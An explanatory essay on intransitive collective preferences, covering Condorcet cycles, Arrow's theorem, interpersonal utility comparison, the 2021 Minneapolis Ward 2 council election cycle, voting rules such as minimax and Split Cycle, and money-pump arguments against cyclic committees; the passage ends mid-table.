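# Intransitive collective preferences: whether they can be rational, and whether to replace them with summed utilities

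## Cycles, orderings and utility scales

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet noticed that a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even though every voter ranks the three consistently. Some people conclude from this puzzle, one of the oldest in the field, that majorities are irrational. Others conclude that votes carry too little information, and that a group should instead measure how much each outcome is worth to each person and add up the results.

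Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, illustrates the puzzle with snacks. Three friends have to buy one snack for all of them, and nothing matters except giving people what they want. They rank the options like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | apples | bananas | cherries |
| Betty | bananas | cherries | apples |
| Chico | cherries | apples | bananas |

The friends vote on two snacks at a time, and each vote is decided two to one. Apples beat bananas because Alan and Chico prefer them, bananas beat cherries because Alan and Betty prefer them, and cherries beat apples because Betty and Chico prefer them. The majority's preferences form a cycle, which is a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start. Each friend's own preferences are consistent, but the cycle arises because a different pair makes up the majority each time.

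Now suppose the friends can also report how much they care, on a scale that means the same for all three:

| | Alan | Betty | Chico | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Bananas | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Cherries | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The sums put apples first, bananas second and cherries last. A ranking by sums can never cycle, because it orders the options by number. The votes come out as before, since nobody's order has changed. Muñoz points out that they would be the same even if Alan's desires were a million times stronger. He thinks this makes majority rule a poor principle for deciding which outcome is better, but a much more reasonable way of counting voters.

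Summing also has a weakness, because the result depends on how each person's utilities are scaled. If we divide all of Alan's numbers by ten, he gives apples 1, bananas 0.5 and cherries 0. The sums become 2, 2.5 and 3, which reverses the group's ranking. Alan still ranks the fruits in the same order, and bananas are still halfway between his best and worst options. The only change is how much a gain for Alan counts against a loss for Betty or Chico. Weighing one person's gains against another's losses is an interpersonal comparison, and most of the case for or against summing depends on where such comparisons come from.

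### Orderings, ties and gaps

To prefer A to B, in the sense of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, is to take A to be more desirable or choice-worthy than B. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, built his account of rankings out of one relation, "preferred or indifferent", which amounts to "at least as good as". Three cases matter here:

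- A is strictly preferred to B if A is at least as good as B, but B is not at least as good as A.
- A and B tie if each is at least as good as the other.
- There is a gap between A and B if neither is at least as good as the other.

Arrow's first axiom rules out gaps by making every pair comparable. A gap differs from a tie because a small improvement to one option breaks a tie but usually leaves a gap in place. Someone who finds two identical job offers equally good will take whichever adds a hundred dollars to the salary. But someone who cannot rank a career in law against a career in music will usually still be unable to rank them after the law firm adds a hundred dollars.

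A preference is transitive if A is preferred to C whenever A is preferred to B and B to C. Arrow's second axiom is stricter because it applies the same requirement to "at least as good as", which also covers ties. Acyclicity is weaker and only rules out chains of strict preference that return to their start. A group that prefers A to B and B to C but ranks A and C equally violates transitivity without having a cycle.

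A weak order is a ranking that compares every pair of options and satisfies Arrow's second axiom, transitivity. It is called "weak" because it allows ties. An incomplete ordering is also transitive but can leave some pairs unranked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, people in many everyday cases neither have nor need complete preferences. For example, a diner who knows that she wants the soup can leave the other twenty dishes unranked.

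A utility function assigns one number to each outcome, higher for the more preferred and equal for ties. Any weak order over finitely many outcomes has such a function, which scores each outcome by the number of outcomes it is at least as good as, including itself. Alan's apples get 3, his bananas 2 and his cherries 1. If X is strictly better than Y, then by transitivity X is at least as good as everything that Y is at least as good as. X is also at least as good as itself, and Y is not at least as good as X, so X gets the higher score. If X and Y tie, transitivity implies that they are at least as good as exactly the same outcomes, so they get the same score. These two cases are enough because a weak order ranks every pair of outcomes.

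The recipe works only for a finite list, but the result holds for any countable set (Cleveland, *Introduction to Decision Theory*). It can fail for larger sets. For example, someone might care about two goods that come in any quantity and always take the bundle with more of good 1, however small the difference, comparing good 2 only to break ties. The economist Gérard Debreu proved that no standard utility function represents this preference (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Preferences*). The problem doesn't arise in any of the examples with snacks, candidates or treatments.

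Every utility function yields a weak order. Of any two numbers, either one is greater or they are equal, so a utility function cannot leave a pair of outcomes unranked. It also cannot produce a cycle. People fairly often ask for "weak orderings instead of utilities". Taken literally, this would change very little when there are finitely many outcomes, because anyone who has the weak order can write down utilities that represent it. Sometimes they object only to reading anything into the distances between the numbers. Usually, though, they want to leave some pairs unranked, which requires an incomplete ordering.

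Preference rankings don't show how far apart the options are. The textbook *Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory* notes that asking people whether they would prefer a banana to an apple yields a numerical measure of their tastes, but never one with a well-defined unit or zero. Alan's ranking can be represented by 3, 2, 1 or equally well by 1000, 2, −5. If all three friends use 3, 2 and 1, every snack totals 6 and the group has a three-way tie. If Alan alone switches to 1000, 2, −5, apples win by a wide margin. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences, so the result of adding them depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

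### Arrow's theorem

Is the cycle a peculiarity of majority voting, which some cleverer rule would avoid? Earlier writers had studied particular voting methods one by one. Arrow, who was still a graduate student, started instead from conditions that a good method might have to meet, and asked which methods meet them. The method takes in one weak order from each member and returns a ranking for the group. In the form that has since become standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, the conditions are these:

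1. The method works whatever weak orders the members turn out to have. (Three people and three options already allow 2,197 combinations.)
2. The group's ranking is always a weak order, so it has no cycles and no gaps.
3. If every member strictly prefers A to B, so does the group.
4. There is no dictator, meaning no member whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others want.
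5. How the group ranks A against B depends only on how the members rank A against B. This is the "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

Arrow proved that with three or more options no method meets all five.

Majority voting meets every condition except the one that requires a weak order, and letting Alan decide everything violates only the ban on dictators. The Borda count, which gives points for places in each voter's list, always produces a weak order but violates independence. Suppose three voters rank four candidates, with 4 points for a first place down to 1 for a last. One voter has the order A, B, C, D and the other two have B, A, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the lone voter then moves B from second place to last, A wins by 10 to 9, even though nobody has changed their mind about A against B. A group can also avoid the conflict between the conditions if its members'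 preferences are less varied. If an odd number of people all judge the options along one line, say from cold to hot, and each likes an option less the further it lies from their own favourite point, majority voting cannot cycle. Arrow explored this kind of restriction in 1950.

Schwartz (2018), in *Social Rationality*, points out that Arrow's assumptions force a breakdown of transitivity either in the group's strict preferences or in its ties, and ties can be intransitive without any cycle. The theorem therefore doesn't prove, as people often say, that every voting method runs into cycles. Suppose a group of two, Alan and Betty, ranks one snack above another when both prefer it and declares a tie when they disagree. Both prefer bananas to cherries, but they disagree about how apples compare with each. So bananas beat cherries, and apples tie with both. No weak order allows this, but the group's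 strict preferences contain no cycle.

Independence is the most criticized of Arrow's conditions. Arrow defended it with an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have submitted their rankings, arguing that officials should cross out the dead candidate's name and use the rest of each ranking. The Stanford entry points out that nobody's preferences change in this example, whereas the condition concerns what happens when preferences change. It also reports Gerry Mackie's objection that, in the 2000 American presidential election, independence forbids using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to help settle whether they preferred Al Gore or George W. Bush, even though Nader was on the ballot and so was hardly irrelevant in the ordinary sense. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, blames the condition on an unreflective use of logical positivism (roughly, the doctrine that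 only what can be observed is meaningful) in the welfare economics of the time, and thinks economists were wrong to treat the theorem as a disturbing paradox.

There is a good case for Pearce's side, because Arrow's theorem leaves out the strength of people's preferences. The methods it covers use only each person's ordering of the options. They have no information about whether Alan prefers apples to bananas slightly or strongly, or about how his preference compares in strength with Betty's. Arrow excluded this information deliberately because he thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. He restated his result as a conditional, saying that if we exclude interpersonal comparisons of utility, the only otherwise satisfactory methods that work for a wide range of preferences are dictatorial or impose some rankings whatever the members want. Someone who thinks such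 comparisons make sense can therefore accept the proof and take it as a reason to use them.

### Numbers from gambles

The best-known proposal for deriving real intensities of preference, rather than using utility numbers only as labels, comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who studied choices among gambles in the 1940s. We can fix Alan's number for apples at 10 and his number for cherries at 0. We then offer him either bananas for certain or a gamble that gives apples with probability *p* and cherries otherwise, and adjust *p* until he doesn't care which he gets. If that happens at *p* = 0.5, bananas get 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it happened at *p* = 0.8, they would get 8.

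Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are numbers assigned to prizes so that a person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility, weighted by the probabilities. Such numbers exist only if the person's preferences among gambles meet three conditions. The preferences must form a weak order, no prize may be so good or bad that no change in the odds could compensate for it, and mixing the same third prize into two gambles, with the same probability in each, must not reverse the preference between them.

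These numbers carry more than an order. It now means something that bananas lie halfway between Alan's best and worst snack. But the zero and the unit remain free, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Fix apples at 1 instead of 10 and bananas come out at 0.5, and the new numbers predict exactly the same choices. That is the very change that turned the group's ranking upside down. No experiment on Alan alone, however many gambles it offers him, could settle whether his column should read 10, 5, 0 or 1, 0.5, 0. (Whether a number derived from attitudes to risk measures how much he would enjoy the apples is a further question.)

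In 1970, Amartya Sen reworked Arrow's framework so that each person contributes a utility function instead of an ordering. He found that measurable intensities alone do not remove the impossibility, because the utilities also have to be comparable between people. John Harsanyi's theorem, the main argument for adding von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, raises the same question of whether one person's units can be compared with another's.

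Comparisons between people can avoid Arrow's impossibility result even without information about how strong their preferences are. Suppose each voter gives every option a grade, such as "good", "acceptable" or "terrible", and the group ranks the options by their middle grade. With an odd number of voters, this meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, without measuring how far "good" lies above "acceptable". But it requires people to mean roughly the same thing by each grade, which in effect supplies the comparison between them. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that when people's thresholds for the grades may differ widely, the grades carry no more information than the voters' rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies.

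### Four meanings of "rational"

Arrow took his idea of rationality from the theory of the individual consumer, in which a rational agent has a weak order over the options and picks whatever ranks highest among those available. Of the requirements he wanted to keep, he thought only this one was at all in dispute, and he kept it because dropping it seemed to have such radical consequences. But "rational" can mean at least four different things when applied to a group.

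Calling a group's preferences rational may mean that its ranking is consistent. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), a review of psychological experiments, takes this sense when it applies one definition to "a person, group, or society." The three friends plainly fail this test. It is less clear how much that matters, partly because some critics deny that a group can be irrational. James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had applied a property of individual choice to collective choice. Arrow then gave a different reason for wanting transitivity: a group's decision should not depend on the path taken to reach it. Charles Plott later found that this doesn't require a full weak order. It is enough that the group can compare every pair of options and that its strict preferences are transitive. The requirement is disputed even for individuals. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (Baumann 2022)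 argues that transitivity constrains rational preference only in some cases.

Calling a group's preferences rational may also mean that nobody can exploit the group. The standard worry is the money pump, a series of trades, each of which the agent prefers to make, that leaves it worse off for certain. Suppose the friends hold a bag of cherries and a shared purse. A trader offers bananas in exchange for the cherries and ten cents, and Alan and Betty vote yes. Next he offers apples for the bananas and ten cents, and Alan and Chico vote yes. Then he offers the cherries back for the apples and another ten cents, and Betty and Chico vote yes. The friends have their cherries again and are thirty cents poorer. This works only if they vote on each trade as if no other were coming, and real committees may well not do that.

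"Rational" may also mean that the group can justify its choices to its members. A cycle makes this difficult because whatever the friends buy, some pair can complain that they both preferred something else. If the friends buy apples, for example, Betty and Chico can complain that they both wanted cherries. Summing utilities lets the group reply that Alan had more at stake, provided Betty and Chico accept the scale. But a group can rank its options consistently and still be unable to justify its choices. If Alan always decides, the group has a weak order but no justification to offer Betty. A method that is easy to defend can also produce cycles. *How vicious are cycles of intransitive choice?* catalogues settings in which people choose intransitively because they follow a rule that they can justify on ethical grounds, typically when they choose as a group or on a group's behalf.

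Finally, "rational" may mean that the group gets its members what they want. The friends want a snack, and a ranking of snacks is useful to them only as a way of getting one. If they draw lots, they will get a snack that isn't Pareto-dominated, meaning that no other snack would have been better for one of them and worse for none, because every snack is somebody's favourite. A transitive ranking can do worse. Suppose the friends had a standing rule that apples come first, bananas second and cherries last, whatever anyone wants. Their ranking would always be a weak order and no trader could money-pump them, but they would buy apples even when all three were sick of them.

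## A city election in which every leading candidate lost to another: Minneapolis, 2021

On 2 November 2021, voters in Ward 2 of Minneapolis chose a member of the city council. Three of the five candidates had a serious chance: Cam Gordon, the Green incumbent; Yusra Arab of the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party, as the Democrats call themselves in Minnesota; and Robin Wonsley Worlobah, a democratic socialist. Voters could rank up to three candidates, so anyone with the ballots can work out how each candidate would have done against each of the others. The mathematicians McCune and McCune (2021), in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, did so and found a cycle:

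- Arab beat Gordon by 4,324 votes to 4,098.
- Gordon beat Wonsley Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635.
- Wonsley Worlobah beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037.

This is the same pattern as the three friends and their snacks, but with 9,527 voters filling a public office. No candidate beat every other candidate in a pairwise majority vote, so the election had no Condorcet winner.

We can check the totals against the ballots themselves. With the other two candidates, Tom Anderson and Guy Gaskin, taken out, the McCunes' data look like this:

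| First choice | Arab second | Gordon second | Wonsley Worlobah second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | – | 908 | 756 | 1,572 | 3,236 |
| Gordon | 801 | – | 1,177 | 822 | 2,800 |
| Wonsley Worlobah | 1,088 | 1,299 | – | 492 | 2,879 |

Arab's 4,324 votes against Gordon are the 3,236 ballots that ranked her first plus the 1,088 that ranked her second to Wonsley Worlobah. The same addition gives the other totals, except that Gordon gets 4,099 votes against Arab instead of the 4,098 in the McCunes' text. The separate tally in Electorama's *2021-Ward-2-Cast-Vote-Record (Minneapolis; 2021-11-02)* (2021) also has 4,099, so the McCunes' figure is probably off by one vote.

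The contest between Wonsley Worlobah and Arab was also the final round of the official count, and Arab asked for a recount. According to the City of Minneapolis' *2021 City Council Ward 2 election results* (2021), the certified result was 4,055 to 4,042, which cut the margin from 19 votes to 13. The cycle survived the recount, but if seven people who preferred Wonsley Worlobah to Arab had ranked them the other way round, Arab would have beaten every other candidate.

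### Majorities of those who had a view

None of the three winning sides contained half the voters. The largest, those who ranked Arab above Gordon, had 4,324 of the 9,527 ballots, and half would have been 4,764. The winning sides fell short of half because many ballots ranked neither candidate in a pair: 1,104 for Arab and Gordon, 1,434 for Wonsley Worlobah and Arab, and 2,184 (23% of all ballots) for Gordon and Wonsley Worlobah.

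So "a majority preferred Gordon to Wonsley Worlobah" means only that more people ranked him above her than the reverse. If a majority had to be more than half of everyone who voted, no leading candidate would have beaten another, so there would have been no cycle. Under the first meaning, Gordon beat Wonsley Worlobah by 73 votes, but 2,184 people ranked neither. If they had been made to choose and 52% had chosen her, she would have beaten both of her main rivals.

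A blank is hard to interpret. Some of these voters may have thought the two candidates equally good (a tie), and others may have been unable to compare them (a gap). A few may have run out of room, since a ballot ranking Arab, Anderson and Gaskin had no space for anyone else.

### How the city picked a winner

Minneapolis uses instant-runoff voting. Officials eliminate the weakest candidates, move each of their ballots to the next choice marked on it, and repeat until someone wins. The round-by-round figures are in the City of Minneapolis' *2021 Minneapolis Municipal Election Results* (2021). Gordon was the one candidate who would have beaten Wonsley Worlobah head-to-head, but once Anderson, Gaskin and the write-ins were out, he was in last place, 79 votes behind her, and was eliminated. Of his 2,800 ballots, 1,177 went to her, 801 to Arab, and 822 dropped out of the count. Wonsley Worlobah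 won the seat with 42.6% of the ballots cast.

Instant runoff always produces a winner or a tie, but it can also give odd results. The McCunes calculate that Arab would have won if 80 of the voters who ranked Arab first, Gordon second and Wonsley Worlobah third had moved Arab down to second, behind Gordon. Gordon would then have overtaken Wonsley Worlobah, who would have been eliminated instead, and Arab would have beaten Gordon in the final round. They also found that Arab wins an instant runoff held only in precincts 1 and 5, and one held only in the remaining nine precincts, but loses when all the ballots are counted together.

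### How often this happens

Cycles at the top of a public election are rare. When the McCunes went through more than 200 American ranked-choice elections, Ward 2 was the only one without a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, had a much larger set of ballots:

| Ballots from | Contests | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 |
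| Australian states and cities | 328 | 0 |
| An online polling service | 22,309 | about 26% |

The first three rows add up to 16 cases in 1,936 elections, or less than 1%. The second American case is a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, where Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

The online polls are very different, but part of the difference comes from ties. The polls that did have a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots for nine options. With so few voters, two options can easily tie, and a tie can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner even when there is no cycle. What people are ranking also seems to matter. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, a 2022 study of a mixed collection that includes Formula 1 results and city rankings, found a strict Condorcet winner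 in 86% of its contests overall but only 37% of the city rankings.

For national politics, the best evidence comes from surveys. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used post-election surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking and worked out the result of every pairwise vote. None of the 212 parliamentary elections lacked a Condorcet winner because of a cycle. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 did, and that cycle disappeared once they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters.

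Arrow knew that cycles cannot occur if everyone judges the options along a single line. Real electorates never fit that condition exactly, but Barbaro and Kurella think a rough fit is enough to keep cycles scarce. In their Dutch data from 2017, for example, the liberal party D66 led the conservative VVD by 15 among 938 respondents, and the VVD led the green party GroenLinks by 8. These leads look small enough for chance to reverse, but reversing only one would change the order of the parties without creating a cycle. Reversing both would create one, but the only ranking that fully supports both reversals is GroenLinks first, VVD second, D66 third, and only 50 respondents held it. A cycle would also arise if GroenLinks overtook D66 while the other two results stood. To test how easily chance could produce a cycle by any route, Barbaro and Kurella redrew each election's sample 10,000 times.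 In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, no redrawn sample contained a cycle.

Barbaro and Kurella conclude that the paradox has virtually no empirical relevance in national elections. That seems right for contests between national parties. But their method doesn't cover contests between individual candidates within a district, like the one that produced the Minneapolis cycle, or votes in legislatures, where members may choose among bills that combine several issues.

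### Can an electorate be irrational?

One response to the Ward 2 cycle is that there is nothing in it to criticize. James Buchanan objected to Arrow in 1954 that calling a group rational or irrational treats it as an organism with an existence apart from its members. No voter in Ward 2 preferred Arab to Gordon, Gordon to Wonsley Worlobah and Wonsley Worlobah to Arab, and a ranked ballot doesn't let a voter express that. If an electorate isn't an agent with aims of its own, its preferences don't have to be consistent.

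Buchanan developed the argument with Gordon Tullock in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in a chapter available on Econlib as *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*. They argued that only individuals choose, and that a group decision is the result of combining their choices under an agreed rule. They saw no reason to expect these results to be orderly, or to think order would be desirable even if different rules could produce it.

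Buchanan went further and thought that cycles could be good for a democracy. In a later essay that Econlib (2013) quotes, he wrote that a stable outcome under majority rule would mean "the permanent imposition of the majority's will on the outvoted minority". When majorities cycle, the losers of one vote can hope to form a different majority later. This argument is reasonable for a tax or a zoning law, which a legislature can revisit, but it applies less well to a council seat, which one person holds until the next election.

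The economist Ian Little made a related point in 1952. He imagined a voting system as a machine that takes in everyone's opinions and prints a card saying "x is better than y". Little denied that the card expresses a value judgment, because every value judgment has to be somebody's. On this view, 9,527 people in Ward 2 made judgments, but the result of the count was not another judgment. He concluded that Arrow's proof was about decision procedures, not welfare economics. Arrow's mathematics can hold even if Little is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* points out that "preference" is partly a term of art in social choice theory, and that Arrow's use of it doesn't presuppose that groups have beliefs or desires.

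Arrow (1963), in *Social Choice and Individual Values*, replied to his critics in notes that he added to the second edition. His defence of transitivity there, that the path taken should not affect the final choice, doesn't rely on a group mind. Suppose Ward 2 had filled its seat through two pairwise votes, with the winner of the first going on to face the remaining candidate:

| First vote | Second vote | Takes the seat |
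|---|---|---|
| Arab beats Gordon | Wonsley Worlobah beats Arab | Wonsley Worlobah |
| Gordon beats Wonsley Worlobah | Arab beats Gordon | Arab |
| Wonsley Worlobah beats Arab | Gordon beats Wonsley Worlobah | Gordon |

The candidate who enters last wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the council member. Little and Buchanan could object to this without giving up anything they had said about agents.

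I think Arrow's reply succeeds against Buchanan, but it supports less than Arrow wanted.

A rule that uses all the pairwise results together does not depend on the order of voting, even when the majorities form a cycle. Its result may still depend on who is running. Without Gordon, Wonsley Worlobah would beat Arab, so if a rule elects Arab when all three run, Gordon's presence has changed the result. Whether that is a fault is a separate question from whether the order of voting should matter.

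In *Rationality and Social Choice*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association, published in 1995, Amartya Sen granted that Buchanan's objection has force against demands for consistency in a voting mechanism. He thought it had much less force when someone is judging which outcome would be better for society, because a person makes that judgment and it should be consistent. Sen also showed that dropping the demand for collective consistency does not by itself avoid Arrow's theorem, because a similar impossibility follows from conditions that link the group's choices directly to its members' preferences. He did not turn against majority voting. Barbaro and Kurella report that he and the economist Eric Maskin have campaigned for electing Condorcet winners, and that in 2017 Sen called for the kind of international count of cycles that Barbaro and Kurella later made.

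The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that elections cannot reveal a popular will. Different reasonable rules can produce different winners from the same ballots, and when there is a cycle, the winner depends on the procedure or on someone's manipulation of it. Riker still valued voting, but mainly because it lets people remove officials. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's historical examples and argued that the alleged cycles mostly rested on mistaken guesses about what voters or legislators had wanted. He also argued that real preferences are usually similar enough for reasonable rules to produce the same winner.

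The newer counts support Mackie on how often cycles occur in mass elections, but Ward 2 looks much as Riker would have predicted. Wonsley Worlobah wins by first choices and by instant runoff, Arab wins by the Borda count, and Gordon beat the official winner head to head. Riker is right that no count could have discovered a single favourite there, but the ballots are far from meaningless. Each of the three beat both Anderson and Gaskin by about 2,000 votes or more, and Anderson beat Gaskin by more than 2,700. If there was a popular will in Ward 2, it put three candidates above the other two and did not settle which of the three should win.

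### Dropping the weakest defeat

The seat still has to be filled, and a winner can be chosen from the ballots without using utilities. The majority margin of A over B is the number of votes for A over B minus the number for B over A. In the original count, the margins were 225 for Arab over Gordon, 73 for Gordon over Wonsley Worlobah and 19 for Wonsley Worlobah over Arab. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. That is Arab, whose only defeat was by 19 votes, or 13 after the recount. Whoever wins, the supporters of one rival can object that more voters preferred their candidate to the winner, and minimax makes the margin behind that objection as small as possible.

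Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, propose a rule that gives the same answer here:

1. In every cycle, find the win with the smallest margin.
2. When all the cycles have been checked, discard those wins. The wins that remain count as defeats.

The rule discards at least one defeat from every cycle, so the remaining defeats cannot form a cycle and at least one candidate is undefeated. If several are, the rule needs a tiebreaker, such as a runoff or a random draw. Ward 2 has only one cycle. After the rule discards Wonsley Worlobah's win over Arab, Arab still defeats Gordon and Gordon still defeats Wonsley Worlobah, but nobody defeats Arab.

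Arrow's theorem does not rule out Split Cycle, because Split Cycle drops two of the theorem's conditions. The first is transitivity. Arab defeats Gordon and Gordon defeats Wonsley Worlobah, but Arab does not defeat Wonsley Worlobah. Split Cycle requires only that the defeats contain no cycle. The second is independence, since Wonsley Worlobah's win over Arab would count as a defeat if Gordon were not running. Holliday and Pacuit defend this in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020). They argue that a cycle shows the electorate's majority preferences to be incoherent, which raises the threshold for one candidate in the cycle to defeat another, though not infinitely. They keep a weaker form of independence. In *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (2022), Ding, Holliday and Pacuit prove that Split Cycle is the only rule that satisfies this weaker form and a list of other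 conditions, including that a majority preference outside any cycle always counts as a defeat.

Wonsley Worlobah's supporters might complain that Gordon spoiled the election for her. Holliday and Pacuit would reply that a candidate has a fair complaint about a newcomer only if more voters prefer the candidate to the newcomer, and here more voters preferred Gordon to Wonsley Worlobah. But this test does not determine which of the three should win, because in any three-way cycle, a candidate who would benefit from a rival's withdrawal loses to that rival.

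Electowiki's *2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 city council election* also reports that minimax methods would have elected Arab, but Todd and Volić list Wonsley Worlobah as the minimax winner. Their result fits another version of the method, which measures a defeat by the number of votes on the winning side instead of by the margin. Arab's defeat then counts as 4,056, Gordon's as 4,324 and Wonsley Worlobah's as only 3,708, so she wins. Her number is low because many people ranked neither her nor Gordon, including 1,572 Arab supporters who had no second choice among the three. Margins ignore those ballots, while the other measure makes a defeat count for less when fewer people rank either candidate. The case for Arab therefore depends on how to treat voters who ranked neither candidate in a contest, as well as on the decision to drop the weakest defeat.

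### Three electorates with the same ballots

A supporter of summed utilities will object that all these methods ignore how much voters care. The 19-vote majority that minimax overrules might have cared a great deal, and the 225-vote majority hardly at all. Could the city have added up how much each result was worth to each voter?

Suppose that every voter gives 10 points to their favourite of the three and 0 to their last choice. Anyone with no second choice gives both of the others 0, and the 612 voters who ranked none of the three are indifferent between them. Then the only thing left to fill in is how much a second choice is worth. Here are the totals on three different assumptions, all of them consistent with every ballot in the table:

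| What a second choice is worth | Arab | Gordon | Wonsley Worlobah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points for everyone | **41,805** | 39,035 | 38,455 |
| 7 points if it is Gordon, otherwise 5 | 41,805 | **43,449** | 38,455 |
| 7 points if it is Wonsley Worlobah, otherwise 5 | 41,805 | 39,035 | **42,321** |

In the first row, for instance, Arab gets 32,360 points from the 3,236 people who ranked her first, at 10 points each, and 9,445 from the 1,889 who ranked her second, at 5 points each. In the second row, the voters who ranked Gordon second like him almost as much as their favourite, and he wins with the highest total. In the third row, the same is true of Wonsley Worlobah. The rankings, and therefore the cycle, are the same in all three rows, but a two-point change in how voters rate a second choice is enough to change the winner.

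The first row amounts to the Borda count, which assumes that every voter values their second choice exactly halfway between their first and third. Barbaro and Kurella describe Borda as using rankings to account for intensity of preference. The ballots contain no evidence for the halfway assumption, though it may be a sensible guess when nothing better is available.

A city could ask voters for scores instead. Honest answers would show which row was closest to the truth, but the problem of interpersonal comparison would remain. If the 2,800 people who put Gordon first had an eighth more at stake than everybody else, their scores should count for an eighth more, and Gordon would win even in the first row, by about 42,500 points to 42,300.

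## A committee led by its agenda: whether cyclic groups can be exploited

In Ward 2, whoever set the order of pairwise votes could have chosen the council member. When a committee divides money, the person who sets the agenda can even leave every member worse off through a series of proposals that each win a majority.

Suppose that Alan, Betty and Chico have $30 each, and that each cares only about how much money they end up with. An outsider proposes new ways to divide the $90, one at a time. A proposal passes if two of the three vote for it, and the outsider keeps any money left over.

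| | Alan | Betty | Chico | In favour | Outsider has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $30 | $30 | $30 | – | $0 |
| First vote | $35 | $35 | $0 | Alan, Betty | $20 |
| Second vote | $0 | $40 | $5 | Betty, Chico | $45 |
| Third vote | $5 | $0 | $10 | Alan, Chico | $75 |

Each member votes yes twice, gaining $5 each time, but loses one vote, which costs Alan $35, Betty $40 and Chico $30. All three would now go back to equal shares, which would complete the cycle, but the outsider has most of their money.

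This looks like the money pump that emptied the friends' purse when they traded snacks. Philosophers developed the money pump argument for a single person, so it helps to see how well it works for one person before asking what it proves about three.

### One person with cyclic preferences

The philosophers Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes used the argument in 1955 to show that cyclic preferences are irrational. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson tells it as a story about an academic with three possible contracts:

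- A is a full professorship at $5,000.
- B is an associate professorship at $5,500.
- C is an assistant professorship at $6,000.

She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the higher rank costs her only a little pay. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. The dean lets her swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging her $20 each time. Like the friends with their cherries, she ends up where she began, but $60 poorer.

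In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz separates two claims in this argument: that an exploiter can take money from anyone with cyclic preferences, and that this makes the preferences irrational.

Many philosophers rejected the first claim, because someone who foresees the later offers can stop trading. We can check this by backward induction, which means working backwards from the last offer. At the third offer, the academic would pay to swap B for A, so accepting the second would leave her with A and $60 less. She would rather keep C and be only $20 down, so she will refuse the second offer. Knowing this, she accepts the first offer and stops there, having bought C for $20, a price she was willing to pay.

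Rabinowicz had accepted this reply himself, but in 1997 he found a pump that works despite it. The exploiter has three chances to make an offer, and he repeats any offer the academic refuses. At the last stage she accepts whatever he offers, because nothing will follow it. If she refuses at an earlier stage, she just ends one step further back in the cycle. She prefers every step to the one before it, even after paying, so she accepts all three offers and loses her $60, even though she knows the plan.

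This reasoning has a weak point. It requires her to predict what she would do after a choice that was itself irrational, and to go on trusting her own good sense at that point. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, therefore looked for a pump that assumes less. Gustafsson's book relies on one that he calls the Upfront Money Pump, in which the first offer that the academic accepts is also the last:

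1. The dean offers to let her keep A for a small fee.
2. If she refuses, he offers her B in exchange for A.
3. If she refuses that too, he offers her C in exchange for A.

She would take C at the third offer. So at the second she is choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first, then, she is choosing between B and A minus the fee, and if the fee is small enough she pays it for a contract she already had. Because every choice she has reason to make ends the sequence, we need not assume that she would trust her judgment after an irrational choice.

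To conclude that she is irrational, Gustafsson further assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would pay at least a tiny amount for it, that only the options still open should affect a choice, and that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could have kept for free. He also assumes that whether your preferences are rational cannot depend on your luck in avoiding people like the dean, so it doesn't matter to him that such deans are rare.

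### The same offers in the opposite order

Foresight helps the committee at first. Suppose all three members know the outsider's plan, and he leaves as soon as they refuse a proposal. Betty can see that the second vote would give her $40 but the third would leave her with nothing. She and Alan therefore vote against the second proposal, which leaves them with $35 each and Chico with $0. The outsider gets $20 and Chico bears the whole loss. The committee stops after one step, like the academic who buys one contract and stops, except that Alan and Betty have each gained $5 at Chico's expense.

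But the outsider can still get all $75. He makes the same three offers in the opposite order and leaves once the committee accepts one:

| Offer | Alan, Betty, Chico | What follows a refusal | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5, $0, $10 | $0, $40, $5 | Alan, Chico |
| Second | $0, $40, $5 | $35, $35, $0 | Betty, Chico |
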